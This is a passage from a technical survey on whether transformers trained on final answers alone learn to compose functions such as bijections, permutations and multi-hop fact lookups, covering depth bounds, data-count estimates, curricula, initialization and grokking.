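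The bound of Chen and colleagues is also extremely weak for realistic sizes. It applies when Hdp is at most n to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ. For networks with the heads and precision above, Hdp is 1,920, and even with two layers the prompt would need more than 10⁸⁰⁰ tokens for the bound to apply. The result is notable because it doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

The remaining argument comes from circuit complexity and fits the bijection task more closely, because the functions can be stored in the weights. It compares two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with gates that take a majority vote over many inputs. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has only a few inputs. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger, though nobody has proved it. David Barrington showed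 in 1986 that composing a long sequence of permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. Liu and colleagues use this to show that a transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and limited precision can't compose such sequences at every length unless the two classes are equal.

This first happens with five objects. Permutations of up to four objects form solvable groups, and for these Liu and colleagues construct networks whose depth doesn't grow with sequence length. Parity is the simplest example, since one layer can count the ones by attending equally to every position. The group in the running example, which permutes three letters, is also solvable. The group of bijections on ten letters is not, because it includes all rearrangements of any five of them.

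Fixed depth is therefore probably too little for composing long chains of bijections, but logarithmic depth is enough. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) strengthens the result for logarithmic depth. It says the earlier construction depends on an unconventional, non-uniform kind of transformer, roughly one that can need a new design for every input length, and proves that highly uniform transformers of logarithmic depth can also compose these chains. In its experiments, the depth needed for successful training closely matched the theory.

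### Twelve layers and two functions

This applies to chains that keep getting longer while the network stays the same. A 12-layer network that applies one function per layer can apply at most 12. With doubling, the same network would manage 2,047 hops, according to Sanford and colleagues' formula. Beyond some length, a direct model of fixed size will fail no matter how it was trained, while a step-by-step model can add another pass for each function.

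A chain of two bijections is far shorter than that. It needs two lookups in a row and perhaps one more layer to fetch the right letter. Each position has 250 function-letter pairs, and every feed-forward layer in the network has 480 hidden units. Even if training needs some spare units, as it seemed to in the step-by-step format, the lookups can be spread over 12 layers. Yet this network failed on the last 125 of 625 chains.

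Pruthi and colleagues found similar trends with three and 12 layers, including near-zero accuracy for direct models on unseen chains of random bijections. This is evidence against lack of depth as the cause, because if depth were the limit, the 12-layer networks should have done clearly better. They look for the explanation in the training data. Ramesh and colleagues suspect the optimization. A network that sees only merged tables would have to work out the separate functions from them, and they think gradient descent more easily leads it to memorize the tables.

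## Why final answers alone rarely teach the separate functions

A direct model could fail on new chains because its training data doesn't determine the answers, because it trained on too few chains, or because gradient descent found another solution that fits the same data. For chains of bijections, algebra and counting rule out the first two explanations.

### What the final answers determine

Take the earlier example of an unseen chain, with F1 and F3 for the first position and F2 and F4 for the second. Training covers F1 F2, F1 F4 and F3 F4, and the test chain is F3 F2. Let F3 swap b and c, and let F4 swap a and c. A learner that sees only final answers can still fill in a merged table for each training chain:

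| Chain | Input a | Input b | Input c |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F2 | a | c | b |
| F1 F4 | b | a | c |
| F3 F4 | c | a | b |

We can work out what F3 F2 does to a from other chains. F3 F4 turns a into c, and F1 F4 turns c into c. Because F4 is one-to-one, it must have received the same letter both times, so F3 turns a into the same letter that F1 turns c into. F2 would then also receive the same letter in both cases, so F3 F2 turns a into whatever F1 F2 turns c into, which is b. Repeating this for the other two letters gives the whole table for the unseen chain (a→b, b→c, c→a), and applying the actual functions confirms it.

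In mathematical notation, where the function on the right applies first, the argument is:

F2 ∘ F3 = (F2 ∘ F1) ∘ (F4 ∘ F1)⁻¹ ∘ (F4 ∘ F3)

On the right-hand side, F1 and F4 cancel with their inverses. This works for any bijections, so three training chains of this kind always determine a fourth. The same argument applies to longer chains if we treat the first function as one part and all the others together as the second.

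The final answers above still don't determine what F1 or F3 does on its own. If we relabel the outputs of all the first functions and undo the relabeling at the start of all the second ones, every final answer stays the same. With ten letters, 3,628,800 different sets of tables fit the data equally well, and all of them give the right answers for in-order chains. But the final answers don't determine the output of the out-of-order chain F2 F1.

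In the experiment with two bijections per chain, Ramesh and colleagues had far more data than this argument requires. As few as 49 chains would determine all 625, if they paired one first function with every second function and one second function with every first function. The largest training set had 500 chains. Each missing chain can be derived from those 500 in about 300 ways, and every entry of every merged table appears about 120 times.

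Pruthi and colleagues found the same failure when they trained models on 80 percent of the 36 possible pairs of six bijections. Their direct models reached 100 percent accuracy in training and 0 percent on the remaining pairs, although each of these can be inferred from the training pairs in about a dozen ways.

Recovering the separate functions seems easier than Ramesh and colleagues suggest, because the task tokens already identify the functions in each chain and a few table lookups are enough to work out a missing one. They suggest the problem is computationally hard because it resembles finding a minimal generating set of a group (a smallest set of elements that produces all the others).

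The lookups amount to treating two inputs as interchangeable because they have given the same result before. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) analyzes this kind of generalization in two-step tasks with n tokens. It proves that the training set must grow as nᶜ, with c between 2 and 2.5, to cover all the necessary substitutions, and attributes this mainly to the data rather than model size. However, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failures above, because training included 80 percent of all chains.

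### The coupon-collector estimate

The estimate by Ramesh and colleagues that a direct model needs about L times as many training chains comes from the coupon collector's problem: how many random draws does it take to get every coupon at least once? Write F for the number of functions. A collector who already has j different coupons gets a new one with probability (F − j)/F, so the average wait for it is F/(F − j) draws. Adding up all the waits gives:

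F(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/F) ≈ F ln F

For 21 functions, the exact sum is about 77 draws.

Ramesh and colleagues assume that a step-by-step model learns a function as soon as it occurs at any position in a training chain. If training chains are sampled at random from all possible chains, with any function allowed at any position, then by the coupon-collector estimate the model needs about F ln F / L chains to see all F functions, where L is the number of functions per chain. For chains of five functions, that is around 15 chains.

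A direct model has to learn each function separately at every depth, so it has L collections to complete, and each gains only one coupon per chain. The slowest collection takes only moderately longer than a typical one, so the number of chains needed is still on the order of F ln F. With 21 functions and five positions, that is about 110 chains, roughly seven times as many as the step-by-step model needs. This ratio approaches L as the number of functions grows.

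The in-order experiments don't satisfy the first assumption, because each function occurs at only one position. Both kinds of model therefore have to see all five choices at each of five positions, which takes about 18 chains on average. The estimate predicts no gap between the formats, but the measured gap is widest here, with step-by-step models needing about 100 chains and direct models more than 2,000. For chains of two bijections with 25 choices each, the same reasoning gives about 110 chains in either format, but direct models failed with 500.

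The estimate goes wrong because it assumes that a direct model learns a separate function from any chain that contains it. The training text contains only the merged table, and it is unclear whether training can separate the functions. Ramesh and colleagues describe their model as highly simplified. Their estimate is best read as the number of chains a direct model would need if training did find the separate functions.

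### From D training tasks to Dᵀ

The counting works much better when the intermediate outputs are in the training data. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks with T steps and D choices at each step, which makes Dᵀ tasks in total. They prove that a learner can handle a new task with a failure probability of at most 2 percent after training on this many random tasks:

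D ln(100DT)

This is another coupon-collector problem. The probability that none of n random tasks includes a particular choice at a particular step is at most e^(−n/D). There are DT combinations of choice and step, so the probability that at least one is missing is at most DT·e^(−n/D), which falls to 1 percent at the value of n given above. The other 1 percent allows for mistakes in identifying the new task, which the learner must do from solved examples because there are no task tokens.

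For five positions with five choices each, the formula gives 40 chains out of 3,125. The step-by-step transformers of Ramesh and colleagues needed 30 to 100, so the formula fits them well, even though the proof is about a different kind of learner. That learner estimates each step separately from a finite list of candidate rules and has unlimited examples of every training task.

To test whether transformers could match this, Abedsoltan and colleagues mainly used sparse parity. Each task has k secret positions in a string of d bits, and the answer is 1 if those positions hold an odd number of ones. If the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4, the answer for 01000 is 1. With written steps, the network outputs the running parity after each secret position, which is 0 1 1 in this example. The prompt contains solved examples for one set of secret positions, followed by a new string.

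With 15 bits and written steps, about 122 training tasks were enough for more than 95 percent accuracy on unseen tasks. This was true for any number of secret positions from three to seven. With seven there are 6,435 tasks, so the networks could solve more than 6,300 that were not in training. (The formula gives 139 training tasks for this case.)

Abedsoltan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the next secret position from the network's last attention layer, and they were right 91 to 100 percent of the time. This suggests that the network first identifies the current step's rule and then applies it, although a classifier can sometimes read out a value that the network doesn't use.

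Without written steps, the networks did only slightly better than chance on new tasks, however many tasks they trained on. The test used ten bits and two secret positions, so there were only 45 tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues explain the failure with the same formula. They treat a task without steps as a single step with one choice for each pair of secret positions. D is therefore 45, and the formula gives 379 training tasks, more than the 45 that exist.

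But the theorem only shows that a certain number of tasks is enough, not that fewer would fail. The final answers also contain enough information here, since each solved example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, and ten examples usually leave just one. As with the bijections, the answer can be worked out from the data, but training doesn't lead the network to a method for doing so.

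The results with written steps extend to tasks other than parity. In a task that mixes additions and multiplications in any order, training on a few hundred sequences of operations was enough to generalize to more than 33 million. In a task that translates a word through a series of languages, the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, not its logarithm. Abedsoltan and colleagues think errors probably accumulate along the chain, which their theorem doesn't account for.

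These results depend on choosing the training tasks at random. With ten bits and three secret positions, there are 120 tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed the 20 tasks whose second secret position is 5 and trained on the rest with written steps. Accuracy on the missing tasks was 45.6 percent, no better than guessing, although position 5 had often been the first or third secret position in training. When they instead removed every task whose secret positions include both 4 and 6, accuracy on those tasks was 96.2 percent. The networks could combine two choices that had never occurred together in training, but they couldn't use a choice at a step where it had never occurred. This contradicts the assumption that a step-by-step model needs to learn each function only once. It also shows that a training set can include nearly all the tasks and still leave out a choice at one of the steps.

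### Learning from long chains only

For long compositions, final answers can be so uninformative during training that a network doesn't even learn the chains it trains on. Wang and colleagues prove this for the task described earlier, which they call k-fold composition:

f(σ, x) = (σₖ ∘ πₖ ∘ … ∘ σ₁ ∘ π₁)(x)

Here x is one of N elements. The permutations σ₁ … σₖ are given in the prompt and change with every example, while π₁ … πₖ are fixed and hidden. There are (N!)ᵏ possible sets of hidden permutations, so identifying the right one takes about kN log N bits. In principle, about kN examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

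The lower bound applies to statistical-query learners, which can query only the average of some quantity over the data, not individual examples. Each answer can be off by up to τ. Gradient descent roughly fits this description because a gradient is an average over examples. Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical-query learner must either make at least N^Ω(k) queries or have a tolerance τ of at most N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) grows at least in proportion to k. The average over n examples typically has an error of about 1/√n, so a tolerance that small requires a number of examples exponential in k.

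Final answers alone rarely teach the separate functions because partly correct solutions are hardly better than wrong ones. Suppose a learner has some of the hidden permutations right and guesses the rest at random. Because the permutations in the prompt are random too, each guess typically divides the learner's advantage over chance by about N − 1. With ten elements and five guesses, the remaining advantage is around one in 60,000, and detecting it takes billions of examples. The loss barely improves until the learner has nearly all the hidden permutations right, so gradient descent gets very little signal. Wang and colleagues compare this to parity, where knowing all but one of the secret positions does not help predict the answer.

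This bound doesn't explain why direct models fail on unseen chains of bijections. It concerns learning the training distribution, which direct models do with little trouble, even on new input strings. In a fixed chain like F1 F2, the input letter determines the output letter, so gradient descent can use a strong correlation from the start. The k-fold task has no fixed merged table because every prompt contains new permutations. The bound also becomes severe only for long chains, while direct models already fail with two bijections.

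More generally, hardness results for compositions typically show only that some function in a class is hard to learn, as *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out. They don't show how hard a particular function is.

### Adding shorter chains

The exponential requirement disappears if training also includes shorter chains. Wang and colleagues train a transformer in stages on compositions of one pair of permutations, then two, four and so on up to k. In the first stage, the correct answer is σᵢ(πᵢ(j)) for some position i and element j. The other permutations in the prompt are independent of this answer, so their contributions average out of the gradient. The remaining gradient directs attention from j to πᵢ(j). In each later stage, a new layer only has to join two results from the layer before, as in the doubling constructions described earlier.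 They prove that on the order of k⁴N⁶ examples per stage are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which is a large number but polynomial in k.

Wang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for training on all these lengths at once, so the stages are unnecessary. Until a layer has learned something, it spreads its attention evenly, and the layers above it get essentially no gradient. The layers therefore learn one after another, even though the data contains short and long chains from the start.

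Both proofs fix in advance the matrices that determine what each attention layer copies. This simplifies the problem, though it doesn't reveal the hidden permutations. If these matrices started at zero, as the attention patterns do, they would get no gradient on average. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a standard transformer that learns all its weights. It learned the task for four pairs of permutations when trained on 100,000 examples divided evenly among one, two and four pairs, but not when trained only on four pairs.

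*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves a stronger guarantee for a different training procedure, AutoLearn. The number of examples and queries AutoLearn needs grows more slowly than any power of the chain's length. It can use an ordinary learner, such as next-token prediction, for the basic steps.

Several of the successful one-pass models described earlier, including those of Sanford et al., Liu et al., and Kohli et al., were also trained on easier material.

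Short chains aren't always enough, though. In the five-position experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, identity padding leaves many chains with only one or two real functions. A random sample of 2,000 chains includes about 13 of the 20 chains with one real function and about 100 of the 160 with two, but the direct models trained on such samples didn't generalize to the other chains.

Learning can also depend on whether the short and long examples appear together. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained eight-layer transformers to compute b^(aˣ) modulo 59, inferring a and b from solved examples in the prompt. In one version, each training sequence contained examples of aˣ, then bˣ, then the composition. In the other, each sequence contained only one kind of example, but the network saw the same kinds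 in the same proportions overall. Neither version included the intermediate value in the composition examples.

Both kinds of network did fairly well on new combinations of a and b once they had seen enough solved examples of the composition. But only the networks trained on mixed sequences could often solve the composition before seeing any examples of it. Lee and colleagues could also read the intermediate value much more accurately from the middle layers of these networks than from those of the others. This value is aˣ modulo 58, while the single-function examples show aˣ modulo 59, so the networks weren't just copying an earlier answer.

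To check whether the networks used the single-function examples, Lee and colleagues replaced those examples with ones for the wrong a and b. Networks trained with only a few examples of the composition per sequence then failed completely. Those trained with 16 examples of the composition, and only four of each single function, recovered slightly as more examples of the composition appeared. In those networks, the intermediate value was easy to read at the first example and much harder afterwards. They apparently composed the functions when they had no alternative, and otherwise relied partly on inferring the whole composition from its examples.

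### Memorization as the competing solution

Composing bijections takes fewer lookups than memorizing the merged tables, but that gives it no advantage in the training loss. Gradient descent may also reach memorization more easily, as Ramesh and colleagues suspect. A network can improve one entry of a merged table without changing anything else, whereas an intermediate letter is useful only once a later layer has learned to use it. This explanation is plausible, but the bijection experiments don't test it.

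Other experiments show that the starting weights can determine which of the two solutions a transformer learns. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on pairs of additions, showing them only the final answer. The tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Of the 16 ordered pairs, 14 have correct answers in training. The pair (3, 4) is always given the answer x − 6 instead of the correct x − 10, and the pair (4, 3) is missing from the training data.

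A network's answer to (4, 3) shows what it has learned. If it has learned the separate functions, it gives x − 10. If it has learned only that the order of the two tokens doesn't matter, it copies the wrong answer from (3, 4) and gives x − 6. No other pair subtracts 10, so the network can't get the correct answer by reusing the merged function of a different pair.

The result depended on the size of the random initial weights, which Zhang and colleagues drew from a normal distribution with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to a layer. Networks output x − 10 when these weights were small (large γ) and x − 6 when they were larger. Deep networks with even larger weights did badly on new inputs for the pairs they had trained on. GPT-2 models showed the same trend. For each setting, the researchers tried nine learning rates and reported the best accuracy for each of the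 two answers, so the results show which solutions training can find more than what a typical run would produce.

Their explanation is that a network that starts with small weights has to build up its capacity during training, so it first finds the simplest solution, which is to learn four separate functions. A network that starts with larger weights can fit the data with smaller changes, and learns ten mappings, one for each unordered pair. With still larger initial weights, it memorizes individual examples. Consistent with this, many weight vectors in the networks with small initial weights ended up pointing in a few common directions, while those in the other networks did not.

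Higher weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also favored learning the separate functions, within limits. On three more complex datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that small initial weights with high weight decay consistently beat the opposite combination. On COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical forms, both combinations reached over 99 percent on ordinary test sentences with enough training data, but they differed clearly on new kinds of sentences. Because both settings changed together, these comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

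This probably doesn't carry over to random bijections. In the networks that learned the separate additions, the first attention layer brings the input number to both function tokens, and the second combines the two results. The second function never has to operate on the output of the first. That works for additions because the order doesn't matter and the total change is the sum of the individual changes. It doesn't work for random bijections, because F2 has to be applied to the letter that F1 produced.

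Still, the failures of direct models on bijections might partly reflect the training settings. Ramesh and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.001, a tenth of the low setting Zhang and colleagues used on PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step logical reasoning, although these values aren't strictly comparable between experiments. Training was also fairly short, at 100 epochs for Ramesh and colleagues and 100 to 200 for Pruthi and colleagues. The looped network of Kohli and colleagues needed thousands of epochs before it could answer the held-back questions.

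## When direct training does generalize

Direct models sometimes handle chains that were absent from training. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to composition equivalence, where a test chain is a new sequence of task tokens but has the same merged table as another chain the model has already learned.

### Bijections and string functions

Their experiments compare two sets of six functions. The first set consists of random bijections on the 26 letters, none of which maps a letter to itself. The researchers compared every pair of chains on 1,000 strings and found no two that amounted to the same function. The second set consists of common string operations:

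- shift replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet
- sort puts the letters in alphabetical order
- mode returns the most frequent letter
- filter keeps only the vowels
- concatenate joins two strings
- union joins two strings and drops repeated letters

Different compositions of the functions in this second set often give the same output. Mode outputs a single letter, so sorting right before it or right after it makes no difference. Concatenate and union give the same result whenever no letter repeats.

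Each chain uses two to six of the six functions, without repeats, so there are 30 chains of two functions and 720 chains of six. A random 80 percent of the chains are used for training and the rest for testing. With 24 of the 30 pairs in training, one can still derive a missing pair of bijections from the others in six or seven ways on average.

The researchers trained separate three-layer networks for the two formats, each on 100,000 sequences. They also compared absolute and relative position encodings. Scores are exact match on unseen chains, averaged over five random seeds. One version of the experiment uses chains of only real functions, while the other pads the chains to seven positions with identity functions.

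| Functions | Identity padding | Direct | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijections | No | 0% | Near perfect |
| Bijections | Yes | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| String functions | No | Well above zero, especially for four to six functions | Near perfect |
| String functions | Yes | Near perfect | Near perfect |

Padding makes such a difference because it creates many versions of the same chain. With I for the identity, the two functions of the running example could appear in any of these forms:

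```
F1 F2 I | a c b | a b c
F1 I F2 | a c b | a b c
I F1 F2 | a c b | a b c
```

There are 21 ways to place two functions in seven positions without changing their order. A random split leaves about 17 of them in training, so nearly every test chain has the same merged table as several training chains. To get a test chain right, a direct model only has to recognize that the identity tokens make no difference.

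Even this generalization takes a lot of data. In a follow-up with six bijections and one identity, each chain has seven equivalent versions. Direct models needed four or five of them in training before they could answer the others, whereas a model that had learned to skip the identity would need only one.

### Varying the amount of equivalence

For the string functions, many equivalences are only approximate. Pruthi and colleagues therefore scored each pair of six-function chains by how often they gave the same output on 1,000 random inputs. They linked two chains if the score was above 1 percent, and treated all chains connected by such links as one equivalence class. They put half of the chains in training and controlled how many test chains shared a class with a training chain.

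Direct models got 0.4 percent of the test cases right when no test chains shared a class with training, 10 percent when half did, 45 percent when 70 percent did, and 78 percent when all did. If one shared member were enough, the 10 percent figure should have been closer to 39 percent, half of 78. The shortfall fits the finding that models need several members of a class, as does the lower accuracy on small classes.

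The cutoff of 1 percent is very low, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stricter definitions of equivalence:

| Cutoff for a link | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when no test chain shares a class with training | 4% | 8% | 28% | 68% | 84% |
| Accuracy when every test chain does | 70% | 73% | 84% | 88% | 91% |

(Their text gives slightly different values for the upper row: 1 percent at the lowest cutoff and 85 percent at the highest.)

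The upper row rises because a high cutoff still allows partial matches between training and test chains. At a cutoff of 95 percent, for example, a test chain may agree with a training chain on 94 percent of inputs. A model that answered each test chain with the output of the most similar training chain could therefore score no higher than the cutoff. The measured accuracies stay below that limit at every cutoff except the lowest, where accuracy is 4 percent and the limit is 1 percent. Direct models could have reached nearly all of these scores without composing anything, although this doesn't prove that they copied.

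The effect also appears in larger networks. Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained Google model with about a billion weights, showed the same rise after fine-tuning on the string functions. Pruthi and colleagues also found that equivalence had an effect in a coding test with Llama 3 8B.

They use equivalence to reinterpret the earlier results of Ramesh and colleagues, whose direct models scored well above zero on chains of five bijections. Besides noting that the averages include trained chains, they point to identity padding as a source of equivalences, but this doesn't fit the experiment's design. Each function had its own position, so an in-order chain with F1, F2 and three identities could only be F1 F2 I I I. Padding therefore creates no equivalences among the 3,125 in-order chains, and probably only one or two pairs coincide by chance. Padding does create equivalences in the variant that allowed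 the same four functions at every position, but that variant used the step-by-step format.

### A bijection and a permutation

In the mixed experiment of Ramesh and colleagues, direct models trained on 250 of the 625 pairs of a permutation and a bijection generalized to all 625. A model that had memorized the 250 pairs and guessed on the rest would have averaged only 46 percent accuracy. This result is a counterexample to the conclusion of Pruthi and colleagues that direct models fail on compositions that produce a new end-to-end function.

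Equivalence can't explain this result, because all 625 pairs are different functions. Rearranging a string of six identical letters changes nothing, so the outputs for such strings identify the bijection. The output for a string of six different letters then identifies the permutation. Copying the output of a similar chain wouldn't be enough either. Two different bijections disagree on at least two of the ten letters, and two different permutations disagree on at least two of the six positions, so the closest training chain would get at most 80 percent of the letters right, and usually far fewer.

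The difference from two bijections is that these two functions work on separate features of the string, the bijection B on values and the permutation on positions. If π(i) is the position from which the permutation takes the letter for position i, the output is:

yᵢ = B(x_π(i))

The order of the two functions makes no difference. Let P move the first letter to the end. Starting from "a c b", F2 gives "b c a" and P then gives "c a b". If P comes first, it gives "c b a", and F2 then gives "c a b" again. But F1 and F2 give different results in different orders because both change the letter's value.

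Attention can therefore fetch the right letter, and the feed-forward layer can look up its new value. The bijection's lookup table is the same for every permutation, so each training pair gives the network information about B that it can reuse with the other 24 permutations.

Partial knowledge also helps more when the network composes a bijection B with a permutation π than when it composes two random bijections. A network that has learned B but not π can narrow each output letter down to the B-values of the six input letters. With two random bijections, learning the second doesn't help until the network has also learned something about the first. Gradient descent can therefore learn B and π separately more easily.

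Ramesh and colleagues only speculate that separate features explain the result, and their experiment doesn't rule out the alternative explanation that the functions commute. Commuting alone doesn't guarantee success. The additions in the experiments of Zhang, Lin and colleagues also commute, but networks learned them separately only when their initial weights were small. In the mixed experiment, the permutation also always came first in the chain. Reversing the task tokens wouldn't change the correct answer, but the model might not process them correctly in that order.

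The result of Pruthi and colleagues therefore holds for the functions they tested, but a direct model doesn't fail just because the end-to-end behavior is new. Composing two random bijections requires the second lookup to use the result of the first, whereas composing the permutation and the bijection does not.

### One addition module for numbers and variables

A direct model can also learn some tasks in which the second step does need the result of the first. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on prompts such as "c=1, b=17, b+19", whose answer is 36. There are 12 variables, and addition is modulo 59. The network has to find the value of b before it can add, but it outputs only the sum.

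The researchers removed about 30 percent of the 3,481 possible number pairs from training in every form. If 1 + 3 was missing, for instance, so was c + 3 when c was 1. They also kept certain variables out of one of the two positions in the sum. After training, the network was right on 99.4 percent of test cases with missing number pairs and 99.6 percent of those with variables in new positions.

The first attention layer connects each assigned number to its variable and brings the names in the sum to the final position. The second attention layer uses these names to fetch the numbers, and the feed-forward layer adds them. That layer's input is almost the same whether a 17 comes from a variable or appears directly in the sum. When Exoo and colleagues ran the addition part without the attention patterns that select the numbers, it gave the correct sum for 99.94 percent of all pairs. The same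 module evidently handles both kinds of prompt.

The network learned to add plain numbers first, in about 5,000 steps. It learned to use variables soon afterwards, but still made some errors on variables in new positions until around step 16,000. Plain sums let it learn addition, the second operation, separately, so the variable task only required it to supply numbers in the form the addition module already used. Exoo and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the network, that if addition is already in place, a gradient step on sums with one variable creates the pattern that retrieves the right number.

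This case is easier than random bijections for two reasons. The variable lookup always comes before the addition, so one copy of the addition module is enough. Addition also has a regular structure, unlike a random lookup table, so a network can infer it from part of the table and add pairs of numbers that never occurred together in training. The network needed about a quarter of all pairs to do this. The test with variables in new positions is closer to an unseen composition, because the network has seen the variables and the addition but not in that arrangement.

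However, the network learned to add two variables reliably only if training contained at least one two-variable example for every five plain sums.

### Two-step recall after long training

Direct models may also fail because training stops too early. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on the kind of single facts and two-step questions that Kohli and colleagues later used. The network fit its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-step questions correctly. Accuracy became nearly perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

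The test questions combine facts that the network had seen individually and in other two-step questions, and they rarely contain a new pair of relations. Given the numbers of entities and relations, each pair of relations has about 20 possible questions, of which about seven were in training. If we treat relations as functions, the test therefore holds out new inputs to familiar chains. The test is still demanding because the facts are random. The network can't directly infer the answer for one starting entity from the answers for seven others, whereas a new string in the bijection task consists of letters whose outputs the network has already learned.

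Wang and colleagues intervened on the network's internal vectors to find out what changed during the long training before it generalized. In the final network, the lower layers find the intermediate entity and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact. This upper-layer lookup developed gradually after the network had fit its training data. Before then, the network had probably memorized most of the two-step answers directly.

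The proposed explanation for the change from memorization to composition is that composition requires storing fewer facts. In this experiment, memorization requires storing 38,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-step answers, excluding the facts held out of the two-step questions. Composition requires at most two copies of the single facts, or 76,000 entries. Weight decay favors the smaller solution but acts slowly once the training loss is low. Consistent with this, the network generalized sooner with stronger weight decay and with a higher ratio of two-step questions to single facts. At a ratio of 18 to 1, it reached 96.7 percent on new questions before it had fully fit its training data. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not speed up generalization in this way.

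By this reasoning, weight decay should eventually favor composing bijections over memorizing their merged tables. But Pruthi and colleagues stopped training after roughly 20,000 to 40,000 steps, when the recall network would also have looked like a failure. Whether direct models would eventually learn to compose bijections is an open question, especially because no function appears on its own in the chains without padding.

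Even after 2 million training steps, the network of Wang and colleagues never learned to answer questions made of facts held back from the two-step training questions. The network in the experiment by Kohli and colleagues also failed on such questions.

A second task shows that this failure depends on one lookup having to follow the other. The network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to identify which of two entities had the higher value of an attribute. After long training, it could also compare entities using facts that had never appeared in a comparison. It looked up both values in the same lower layers and compared them in higher layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. As with the permutation and the bijection, neither lookup depended on the other.

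He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, repeated the recall experiment with networks whose layers share their weights, as in the looped network of Kohli and colleagues. Such a network learned to answer questions combining two held-back facts, but only after about a million steps, ten times as many as it needed to fit the training data. They then added training questions that paired each held-back fact with an ordinary one, with the held-back fact as the first step in some questions and the second in others. With these additions, the network learned to answer questions combining two held-back facts within 300,000 steps, though it still saw none of them in training. Readouts from its layers showed the same intermediate entities as in the network that had trained for longer.

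High accuracy on new questions didn't always mean that a network had found the intermediate entity. When the added questions used the held-back facts only in the second step, accuracy again rose late in training, but the readouts no longer showed that entity. A readout can miss information stored in another form, but fine-tuning gave further evidence that the entity was missing. When He and colleagues taught the networks 2,000 new facts, the network trained this way could not combine them with old ones. The networks that did find the intermediate entity could use a new fact immediately in the first step but not in the second, so sharing weights between layers evidently doesn't make every fact available at every step.

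### More steps and more data

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much data a direct model needs as the number of steps grows. They trained small GPT-2 models on questions with two, three or four relations, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" All single facts were in training. The larger of their two datasets has 500 entities and 20 relations, and 20,000 two-step training questions were enough for 99.9 percent accuracy on new ones. Longer questions required far more:

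| Training questions | Accuracy, three steps | Accuracy, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | – | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | – | 100% |

(There are only 800,000 possible three-step questions, so the last two rows don't apply to them.)

The test again holds out random questions, each defined by a starting entity and a sequence of relations, rather than whole sequences. There are 160,000 sequences of four relations, so with 2 million questions each one appears with 12 or 13 different starting entities on average. The successful models had therefore almost always seen the sequence in a test question, just not with that starting entity. With 20,000 questions, most sequences don't appear at all. These results show that direct models can learn to look up several facts in a row, but not that they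 can handle unseen sequences.

To find out why adding steps increases the training data needed, Yao and colleagues kept four steps but allowed only one relation at each of the first two. The original 20,000 questions were then enough, so the number of possible chains matters much more than the number of lookups, at least up to four. Going from three steps to four reduces the share of all possible questions that the model must train on, from at most a quarter to at most an eighth. But the total number of possible questions grows so fast that the model still needs ten times as many.

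Training on shorter questions first reduced the number of questions needed to learn four steps from 2 million to 100,000. The researchers made sure that no shorter training question was part of a test question. Mixing short and long questions from the start helped only modestly, less than one might expect from the theory of k-fold composition, whose guarantee covers both mixed and staged training. Larger models, with up to 770 million weights, and models pretrained on ordinary text also needed much more data for longer questions.

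Interventions on a trained four-step model showed that it found the intermediate entities one after another in successive layers. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth for transformers whose attention doesn't depend on the starting entity:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here k is the number of steps, p the numerical precision in bits, d the width of the vectors and H the number of attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, the bound requires a second layer only when k exceeds about 1.2 million. The bound supports the claim that depth must eventually grow with the number of steps, but it can't explain why the model used several layers for four steps.

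### Hiding the intermediate states

In all the experiments so far, written steps would make the task easier, but Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, found a case where hiding the intermediate states improves generalization. Their networks learn an artificial world with 1,024 states, in which each action leads from any state to another. The actions are functions in this report's sense, and the states correspond to letters.

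The actions follow a rule that is not explicit in the training data. In one world, L and R undo each other, so if L leads from state 2 to state 1, R must lead from 1 to 2. The researchers removed 5 percent of the single transitions from training, choosing ones that can be inferred from the rule and the remaining transitions. The test therefore holds out individual entries in the functions' lookup tables, not chains of functions.

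In one experiment, networks trained on sequences of two actions. Some could see the state after the first action when predicting the state after the second, as in the step-by-step format. Others received only the starting state and the actions. Networks that saw the intermediate state learned every training transition but did no better than chance on transitions left out of training. Networks that didn't see it averaged 96 percent accuracy on the left-out transitions for three kinds of rule: actions that undo each other, actions whose order doesn't matter, and an action equivalent to two others in a row. This held for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer kind of sequence model).

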